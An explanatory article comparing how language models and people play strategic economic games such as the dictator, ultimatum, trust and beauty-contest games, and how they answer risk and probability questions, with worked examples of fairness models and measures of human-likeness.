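# How language models play strategic economic games compared with social-preference and judgement tasks

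## The games, the comparison tasks and the ways of measuring likeness to people

Experimental economists study behaviour by having people play small games for real money. In one game, a person divides ten dollars with a stranger. In another, each student in a room tries to guess two thirds of the group's average guess. Psychologists similarly ask people questions about risk and probability. These experiments have produced decades of human results, and since about 2022 researchers have put the same games and questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these researchers want to know how a model will act when it bargains or competes on someone's behalf. Others hope that models can replace human participants, at least in the early stages of a study. Both groups need to know whether the models' choices resemble people's.

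How closely a language model resembles people may differ from one kind of task to another. In a strategic game, a player's payoff depends on what other players choose, so choosing well usually requires a belief about what they will do. A social-preference task shows how much a person cares about other people's payoffs. A judgement task has no other player. The participant might put a price on a lottery, or split a budget between options, one of which is labelled the status quo.

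Two early papers set the pattern for this work. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed the Turing Experiment, in which a model has to reproduce a whole sample of participants rather than pass for one person, as in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A program writes the opening of a laboratory record about, for example, a Ms. Olson, and the model completes the line that records her decision. Changing the name creates a new participant. The other paper, which John Horton first drafted in 2023, gave the practice its best-known name, *homo silicus*. In the current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose that economists use a language model as they have long used *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of theory, by giving it money, information and preferences,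 placing it in a situation and seeing what it does. They treat the results as closer to theory than to data, a source of ideas that researchers must still test on people.

### Sharing, trust and cooperation

Economists compare human play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The usual calculation assumes that players care only about their own money. When players take turns, the calculation starts from the last move and works backwards.

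In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money (the endowment) and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything, but many people give some away. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses 28% of the endowment as the human reference value. The choice reveals little beyond the dictator's preference, because the dictator doesn't have to guess how anyone else will behave.

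In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept or reject the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the equilibrium offer is the smallest one possible. But in a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers, less often when the offered share was larger.

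A responder needs only a preference about whether an unfair offer is worth punishing at their own expense. A proposer also needs an estimate of what the responder will refuse. A generous offer may come from a proposer who likes fairness or from a greedy one who fears refusal, so researchers like to run the dictator game as well, where the recipient cannot refuse. The rise in the average from 28% in the dictator game to 40% in the ultimatum game gives only a rough idea of how much the power to refuse adds, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

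The trust game depends more directly on a belief about one other person. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes their design. Two anonymous players each start with $10. The first mover sends any part of this to the second mover, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover returns as much or as little as they like. If the first mover sends *x* and gets back *y*, the first mover ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and the second with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. Sending everything raises the pair's total earnings from $20 to $40. But a selfish second mover returns nothing, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing, so the equilibrium is that no money is sent.

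Of the 32 first movers in that experiment, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. Among the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent, so a first mover who sent money was in effect betting on having the second kind of partner.

The game has since become a standard measure of trust. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Later work cites meta-analytic averages of 50% of the endowment sent and 37% of the available amount returned. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries and found 60% sent and 34% returned. Expected returns and risk aversion helped predict how much people sent, but the best single predictor was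 how much the same person gave in a dictator game, which accounted for 13% of the variation. The amount sent therefore cannot show on its own whether a player trusts the partner or is just generous. To separate the two, a researcher also has to run the dictator game or ask players what they expect to get back, as Kovacs and colleagues did.

These reference values also depend on the rules. In both versions above, the second mover starts with money. In the two experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, the second mover started with none. First movers sent only 29% and 38% of their endowment and got back about 60% and 47% of what they sent, compared with roughly 90% in the 1995 experiment. A model's results should therefore be compared with those of people who played the same version of the game.

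In the public goods game several players decide at the same time how much to pay into a common pot. Kovacs and colleagues used groups of four, each player starting with 10 units of currency; the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each unit a player contributes thus comes back to that player as 0.4 units, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. With *c* for a contribution, player *i* earns

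10 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 16 units. A player who keeps their 10 units while the other three contribute everything ends with 22, and a player who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing ends with 4. A player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and each ends with 10. But a meta-analysis of 27 studies, cited in *Aging and wisdom*, found that people contribute an average of 37.7% of their endowment.

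The prisoner's dilemma is a related game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Bin Tareaf uses, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

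Someone who wants only money can play a single round of either game without any belief about what others will do. Most people are not like that. Many show conditional cooperation, meaning they contribute more when others do, so their choice depends on what they expect others to contribute. Kovacs and colleagues measured conditional cooperation by asking participants how much they would contribute if the others averaged 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, then calculating the slope of each participant's answers against those averages. A slope of 1 means the participant's contribution rises by one unit for each unit increase in the others' average, and a slope of 0 means it does not change with the average.

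When the rounds repeat, players can also respond to history. If two players meet for ten rounds of the dilemma, one of them might cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. Against this strategy, the other player earns 30 points by always cooperating but only 14 by defecting from the start, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The equilibrium of the ten-round game is still defection throughout. Two selfish players defect in the last round because no later round depends on it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. For human play, Bin Tareaf takes from the literature a range of cooperation rates and two trends: cooperation declines over time, and defection rises in the final round.

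Contributions in public goods games follow a similar path, starting at about half the endowment and falling in later rounds. The control group in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation experiment, contributed 4.93 units on average in round one and 3.14 in round ten. Over the same rounds, the participants' guesses about what others would contribute fell from 6.18 to 3.11. Just over half of this small group were conditional cooperators, who match what others give, and about a fifth were free riders. This mixture helps to explain the decline, because conditional cooperators give less as they learn that some people give nothing. A model's average contribution over ten rounds could match the human average without showing any decline.

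### Guessing what others will guess

The beauty contest takes its name from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers competing to pick the face that most other readers will find prettiest. In the laboratory version, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, most often two thirds. Players have to predict the whole group's numbers by judging what its members believe, and generosity plays almost no part.

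The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target, two thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7, and no higher number makes sense. If everyone sees this, no number above 44.4 makes sense, then none above 29.6, and so on down to 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a shorter proof. In any supposed equilibrium with positive numbers, the player who names the highest number can improve their chances by going lower, because two thirds of the average is below that number.

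Nagel's participants played in groups of 15 to 18. With a target of two thirds of the average, their mean first choice was 36.73, and nobody chose the equilibrium, 0. Nagel described their choices using an early form of what economists now call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks naively, and a random pick between 0 and 100 is 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that the others are at level 1 and chooses 22.2, and a level-3 player chooses 14.8. In general, with a target fraction *p*, a level-*k* player chooses 50 × *p*ᵏ, which shrinks towards the equilibrium as *k* grows. Almost half of the choices were close to level 1 or level 2, and no more than about a tenth of players went to level 3 or beyond.

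A variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, drops the odd assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one level below the player. A player at step *k* instead assumes the others are spread across all the lower steps, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts whose only parameter here is the average number of steps. Kader and Lee (2025) fit both models to choices by language models in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, and give the example of an average of 1.5. A step-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. The expected average choice is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the player chooses two thirds of it, 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model.

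Deeper reasoning does not always lead to better play in this game. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so in Nagel's sessions a level-2 player would have come close to winning and a perfect game theorist who chose 0 would have lost. Learning can also look like deeper reasoning. Nagel had each group play four rounds and announced the results after each one. Choices fell from round to round because players started from the previous round's average instead of from 50, but the most common depth of reasoning was still two steps from that starting point.

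Inferring a player's depth of reasoning from a number is risky, because somebody may choose 22 on a hunch. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a simpler game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to reduce this ambiguity. Two players each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The naive request is 20, the largest sure amount. A level-1 player undercuts that by asking for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18 and a level-3 player asks for 17.

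No single request can be an equilibrium, because if both players make it, at least one can earn more by switching. The equilibrium is a random mixture in which every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. The table sets this mixture beside the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv. The last column shows what each request would earn on average against a randomly drawn student, based on those choices.

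| Request | Level | Equilibrium (%) | Students (%) | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 14 | – | 0 | 6 | 14.2 |
| 13 | – | 0 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 12 | – | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 11 | – | 0 | 4 | 11.0 |

The most common request, 17, was also the most profitable. Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them gave undercutting as their reason when Arad and Rubinstein asked afterwards. Those who went below 17 often described their choice as a guess. Some doubt about the other player need not change the best request in this game, since 18 is still best for anyone who thinks that more than 52.5% of opponents will ask for 19. In the beauty contest, however, a little uncertainty about the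 others' level changes the best number, as in the step from 22.2 to 26.7.

### Playing, simulating and predicting

A researcher can ask a model to play any of these games by choosing for itself, to simulate a described person by choosing as that person would, or to predict the probability that a person makes each choice. Published papers sometimes don't distinguish between these tasks, although success at one can mean failure at another.

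A model that always answers 17 in the 11–20 game plays as well as possible against the Tel Aviv students, but it simulates them poorly because two thirds of them chose another number. A faithful simulation would request 20 about 6% of the time and 11 about 4% of the time, and would earn less as a result. A model that predicts the students' choices should assign a probability of 32% to 17 and 30% to 18, and doesn't need to choose a number itself. Similarly, in the beauty contest, a model that reasons many levels deeper than people is more strategically sophisticated by Kader and Lee's standard but resembles people less.

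Outside economic games, Aher and colleagues had models simulate ordinary people answering obscure general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, 660 °C. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion. Such answers would score well on a quiz, but they make the simulated group unlike a real one, in which most people wouldn't know the melting point of aluminium.

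For questions with a few fixed answers, Aher and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible continuation of a text. They take the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose that after the record of an ultimatum offer a model gives 54% to "accept", 36% to "reject" and 10% to anything else. Dividing by 0.90, the total for the two permitted answers, gives a 60% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of rejection. A researcher who simulated the decision many times would get the same shares. Aher and colleagues call the 0.90 the validity rate. They also use it to check the wording of the question, and they advise researchers to bring it close to 1 before looking at any result.

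When a researcher asks a model to state a probability in words, the answer is generated text and need not match the frequencies in the model's own simulated choices. A model might correctly state how people's choices split and still give the same answer each time someone asks it to act as one person.

### Base, post-trained and reasoning models

The choices also depend on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. When it completes a record of an experiment, it writes a plausible continuation, including mistakes where such records contain them.

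Developers then usually train the model further on instructions and on human preferences between answers, so that it follows requests and behaves like an assistant. The result is a post-trained model, called "aligned" in some papers. This training aims for helpful and truthful answers, not for copying a typical person. Aher and colleagues suspect that this training caused the hyper-accuracy distortion, because the earlier GPT models they tested did not seem to show it. Their evidence is suggestive at most, since the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

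A reasoning model is a post-trained model that has been trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the training strengthens the kinds that succeed. It goes further than asking an ordinary post-trained model to "think step by step". Kader and Lee compare three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) with three they call standard (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5).

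The distinction between standard and reasoning models has since become less clear. Kader and Lee point out that standard models released after the first reasoning models may have learned from their output, so a result for standard models in 2024 may not hold for later ones. Some models also let the user switch extended reasoning on or off, so a model's name alone does not show which kind of system produced a result. Bin Tareaf, for instance, ran the Qwen3 models, a Chinese family with downloadable weights, with extended reasoning off.

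### Measuring likeness

The next table gives invented numbers for four people playing a dictator game with $10 and for three simulations of their choices. The retest row shows the same people's choices when they play again two weeks later.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Average | Wasserstein distance | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Retest | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
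| Simulation A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Simulation B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Simulation C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most common measure is the average, on which A and B match the group exactly and C is furthest off. But A's answers are all $2, an amount nobody in the group gave. Researchers call this fault, where answers vary less than people's, variance compression.

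The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, compares whole distributions. It is the average amount by which one set of choices has to shift to become the other. When the groups are the same size, it can be calculated by sorting both lists from lowest to highest, pairing them off and averaging the gaps. For A, two pairs are 0 and 2 and the other two are 4 and 2, so the average gap is $2. B has exactly the right distribution, with two people giving nothing and two giving $4, so its distance is zero.

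However, B has matched those choices to the wrong people. The individual error, or mean absolute error, compares each simulated choice with the choice of the person it represents, and B has the largest error of the three. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to know how a population would divide money, but it matters to one who wants to know what Ann would do.

Simulation C has an individual error of 50 cents. The retest row shows that the four people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by the same amount. This retest error sets a practical limit on accuracy, because people are not perfectly consistent and a simulation can hardly match their choices more closely than they do when retested.

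The largest study to use all of these measures is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,052 American adults played the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma for money, and were invited to play again two weeks later. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, participants' individual error in reproducing their own earlier choices was 0.21. Random guessing gave an error of 0.39, and predicting the sample's average for everybody gave 0.28. Predicting the average uses no information about individuals, yet its error is only 0.07 higher than the participants' own, so an error that looks respectable may be no better than the one from predicting the average.

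Park and colleagues also measure hyper-rationality, where simulated choices are closer than people's choices to the one that maximises earnings. In the dictator example, the earnings-maximising choice is to give nothing, so a simulation in which the four players gave an average of 50 cents, rather than the real $2, would be hyper-rational. Because the measure shows the direction of the error, it helps to distinguish models that lean towards maximising earnings from those that are inaccurate in other ways.

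Even a small Wasserstein distance is little evidence of how a model made its choices. In the 11–20 game, a model that always asks for 17 is 1.34 shekels from the distribution of the Tel Aviv students' requests. A model that draws its requests from the equilibrium mixture is closer, at 0.91, although half of its requests would be 15 or 16, which only 7% of the students chose. The mixture is closer because its requests are spread out, and a misplaced peak adds fairly little to the distance.

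Researchers also have to decide how close a model's result must be to the human value to count as a match. An ordinary significance test checks for a difference between the two, but with few observations it may fail to detect one that exists. Bin Tareaf instead uses equivalence tests, in which the researcher sets a margin around the human value and counts the model as matching people only if there is enough evidence that its result lies within that margin.

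## Dividing money: dictator and ultimatum games

An ultimatum proposer's offer reflects both a preference and a belief about the responder, and a formal model of fairness helps to separate the two. In the best-known model, from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assume inequity aversion, meaning that people dislike unequal outcomes and dislike having less than the other person at least as much as having more.

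### Inequity aversion in numbers

With two players, the value that one of them places on an outcome is

own money − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far this player is ahead).

The gap for being behind is zero when the player is not behind, and likewise for being ahead. The parameter α measures how much a player minds each dollar of being behind, and β how much they mind each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. A player whose α and β are both zero cares only about their own money.

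A dictator with $10 and a β of 0.6 gives half. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, giving away $2 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, and giving $5 is worth 5, because no gap remains. With a β of 0.3, the same three choices are worth 7, 6.2 and 5, so the dictator keeps everything. The threshold is 0.5, because each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two. No dictator in this model gives more than half, and only one with a β of exactly 0.5 would be content to give an amount between nothing and half.

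Human dictators partly fit this picture. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) summarises Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 dictator experiments, in which the two most common gifts were nothing and half. If 56% of a group gave half and the others gave nothing, the average would be the familiar 28%, although nobody gave that amount. Some people give amounts in between, which this simple model does not explain.

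An ultimatum responder who is offered less than half is behind, so α lowers the value of accepting. If α is 0.5 and the offer is $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts. The lowest acceptable share is α / (1 + 2α), which is 25% when α is 0.5 and approaches 50% as α grows.

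The proposer therefore has to guess the responder's α. A proposer who cares only about money should offer $2.50 to a responder with an α of 0.5, but a single cent to one with an α of 0. The offers differ because of the proposer's belief about the responder, since the proposer's preference is the same in both cases. A proposer with a β of 0.6 offers half to either responder.

The model implies two checks on a proposer's play. Proposers should offer at least as much as they would give as dictators, because the responder's power to refuse only adds a reason to give. They should also offer no more than half, because every responder in the model accepts an equal split.

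### What models give as dictators

Early results suggested that language models handle social preferences well. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's choices in several games with those of people on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) gives the number of players as 88,595 and quotes the main result, that the chatbot was on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 favoured fair splits more than people do.

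These two results are compatible because half is one of the two most common amounts people give. A model that gives half every time behaves like many individual people, but it doesn't reproduce the variation across a population.

Later work also found that models give generously. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, to divide 100 units of money. It gave away 46.4% on average. Describing the player as generous in the prompt raised the average only to 49.1%. Describing the player as selfish lowered it to 22.1%, which was still within about six points of the human average.

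Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They found features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts and combined them into a single direction. Pushing the model's activity along this direction raised its gifts in the dictator game, its offers as proposer in the ultimatum game, and the lowest offer it would accept as responder. A responder that had only become kinder would accept lower offers, so the direction seems to have more to do with fairness than with kindness. The push hardly changed the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, which suggests that it did not simply make every number larger.

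A dictator gift may not show how generous a model is in other games. In the same experiments, with no push, the model that gave away 46.4% as a dictator sent only 16.4% as the first mover in a trust game. People in the meta-analyses sent more in the trust game, where the recipient can respond, than they gave as dictators (about 50% versus 28%).

Two other reports of excess generosity come from the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia. Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), a newspaper article from July, reports that models gave 41–68% more than people. When the rules let them take money from the other player, they did so 29% less often than people. If people give 28% of the money on average, the models would have given between 39% and 47%. The article names neither the paper nor the models, but its subject, its date and the project's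 leader, Petr Parshakov, suggest that the paper is Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin's *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game* (2026).

The other study, *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* (Gender differences in the dictator game; Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026), adapted a 1998 experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. The researchers gave twenty participant profiles to five models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, and collected 1,000 decisions about how much of $10 to give away. In the original experiment, men gave $0.82 on average and women gave $1.60. The simulated men gave $3.57 and the simulated women $4.18. The models reproduced the direction of the difference and its approximate size in dollars (61 cents compared with 78), but the simulated women gave only 17% more than the simulated men, while women in the original experiment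 gave almost twice as much as men. People in the original experiment also gave well below the meta-analytic average of 28%, so the models' excess looks larger here than it would against that average.

Reasoning models can also get the direction of an emotional effect right. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), they gave more as dictators after researchers induced sadness, as people do, while models without extended reasoning responded less consistently. A model may therefore help researchers predict which of two conditions will raise giving, even if it is badly wrong about how much people give.

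Language models can fail to reproduce the variation in people's choices. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses six simple dictator games by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which the dictator chooses between two ways to divide the money, Left and Right. People were split in every game except one, where Right was plainly better and everyone chose it. A model with no added instructions chose Right in nearly every game. Giving the model an identity does not reliably solve this problem, since *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) found that a human-like persona alone did not produce human-like giving.

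Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, asked models to estimate how people balance their own interest against that of others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest. Excess giving in simulations may therefore come partly from this error about people, and not only from the models' tendency to act as helpful assistants.

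### Offers to someone who can refuse

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on the same ten models, mostly during 2025, to test whether the models take the responder into account. They copied an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran with 916 villagers in Northeast India, in which the sum to be divided ranged from 20 rupees (less than two hours' local wages) to 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours' wages). Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a matching dictator game. They ran each combination of game, stake and prior wealth 150 times on each model, and every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human.

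Andersen and colleagues wanted to observe many low offers, so they took the unusual step of explaining in the original instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The villagers offered 19% on average, far below the usual 40%.

The table gives averages over the four stakes that the villagers also faced. Polachek and colleagues call two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but their model list gives the technical names of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

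| Model | Gift as dictator (%) | Offer as proposer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4 | 20 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 45 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 38 | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 28 | +13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 | −2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 34 | −12 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 23 | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37 | 6 | −31 |
| Villagers | – | 19 | – |

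Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. Four of them raised their offers by 13 to 16 percentage points, close to the human increase of 12 points, from an average of 28% to 40%. The other five models offered less in the ultimatum game, which no degree of inequity aversion can explain. Newer models did somewhat better. Of the four that Polachek and colleagues tested from November 2025 onwards, all but Sonnet 4.5 raised their average offer.

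Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that offered less in the ultimatum game do not grasp the responder's power to refuse. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the lower offers. Both prompts recommend the minimum, but the ultimatum prompt gives a longer argument for it, so a model that follows advice has more reason to offer little there. In a variant of the ultimatum prompt, the researchers repeated the request to respond as a human just before the answer. By their regression estimate, this one sentence raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points, nearly closing the gap with its dictator gifts. Offers that depend so much on a repeated sentence are weak evidence of whether a model has a stable understanding of the game.

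It is hard to tell from these data whether models are less human-like as proposers than as dictators, because no villagers played the dictator version. Judged only by the size of their offers, models are not clearly worse as proposers. GPT-4 is much closer to the human figure as a proposer (23% against 19%) than as a dictator (49% against the usual 28%). But its offer falls when the responder gains the power to refuse, which is the wrong direction, and the ultimatum game average alone would not show this.

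Models also had trouble reproducing other patterns in the villagers' behaviour. The villagers' offers fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest, although only 24 proposers faced the largest. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell each time the sum increased, and they started at 6%. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of 200 rupees, 19% of 2,000 and 0.5% of 20,000. Earning money beforehand made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but most models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of prior wealth. GPT-4 offered about 15 percentage points less.

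Some models also showed almost no variation. As a dictator with 20 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 runs. With 2,000 rupees it gave 20% on average, and as a proposer with the same sum it offered exactly 40% every time. The villagers' offers out of 20 rupees had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether the other player was a person or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a person. Their averages therefore mix playing with giving advice. All the models except GPT-5 mini ran on a laptop, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

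| Model | Average offer (%) | Average lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25%. The best offer out of $10 is then $2.50, which leaves the proposer with $7.50. Llama 3.2 gives away about two thirds of the money on average and would keep $3.21. GPT-5 mini plays almost exactly as equilibrium theory prescribes, but it would earn less than Llama 3.2 because the responder would reject its average offer of 75 cents, leaving both players with nothing. Kitadai and colleagues similarly found that agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human results.

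Araujo and Uhlig call the offers above half an "altruistic mode" and suspect that training on human preferences causes it. But many of the models' written explanations treat rejection as the main danger and recommend a large offer as the safest way to get anything. In one case Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of the $10 and give $9 to an AI. In the abstract of a later version, Araujo and Uhlig write that these offers reflect the risk of rejection. On that account, the offers come from a poor estimate of what the responder will accept rather than from unusual kindness. GPT-5 mini would then be making the opposite mistake. In one explanation, it recommends offering 1% on the assumption that a rational responder will take any positive amount.

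Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations are weak evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer. The models' choices as responders give some independent support. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered about 92% of a $10 pot, although as a responder it was willing to accept 10% on average. Had it expected the other AI to behave as it did, it would have offered far less. Its offer fell to about 20% when it advised a person, so a fixed taste for generosity does not explain the large offers either. Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game for comparison.

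## Judgement tasks: risk, probability and forecasting

Judgement tasks show how a model handles risk, probability and the wording of a question. Unlike an offer in an ultimatum game, an answer to one of these tasks does not depend on a belief about another player.

### One gamble in two frames

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions in 1979. In the first, people imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most take the certain $500. In the second, they imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000, and most choose to gamble.

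Both questions offer the same outcomes. The sure option leaves a person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, assigns a value to each final amount and weights that value by the amount's probability. Under this theory, a person may prefer the sure option or the gamble, depending on their attitude to risk, but their preference should be the same in both questions.

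Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further dollar matters less than the one before. If the value of a gain is its square root, the sure $500 is worth 22.4 and the even chance of $1,000 is worth half of 31.6, or 15.8, so the sure gain is better. If losses follow the same rule, the sure loss is worth −22.4 and the gamble −15.8, so the gamble is better. The wording changes the choice by moving the starting point. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

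### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put this pair and 15 other classic questions to twelve models. Six of the 16 concern preferences, such as dislike of losses, unknown odds and waiting. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether people trust small samples too much or expect a run of heads to end. The researchers took three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one they assigned to the same generation, and an older one. All twelve came out between 2022 and 2024.

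Each model answered each question 100 times. An answer counted as rational if it followed expected utility theory or the rules of probability, and as human-like if it was the irrational answer that most people give. Any other answer counted as neither. On the framing pair, the only response that counted as rational was taking the sure option both times. Gambling both times counted as neither, although it is just as consistent.

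The table shows results for the four large models. It counts a question only if a statistical test confirmed that more than half of the model's answers were of that kind.

| Model | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
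| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The contrast is clearest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got every belief question right and answered no preference question rationally. Within model families, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more correct answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

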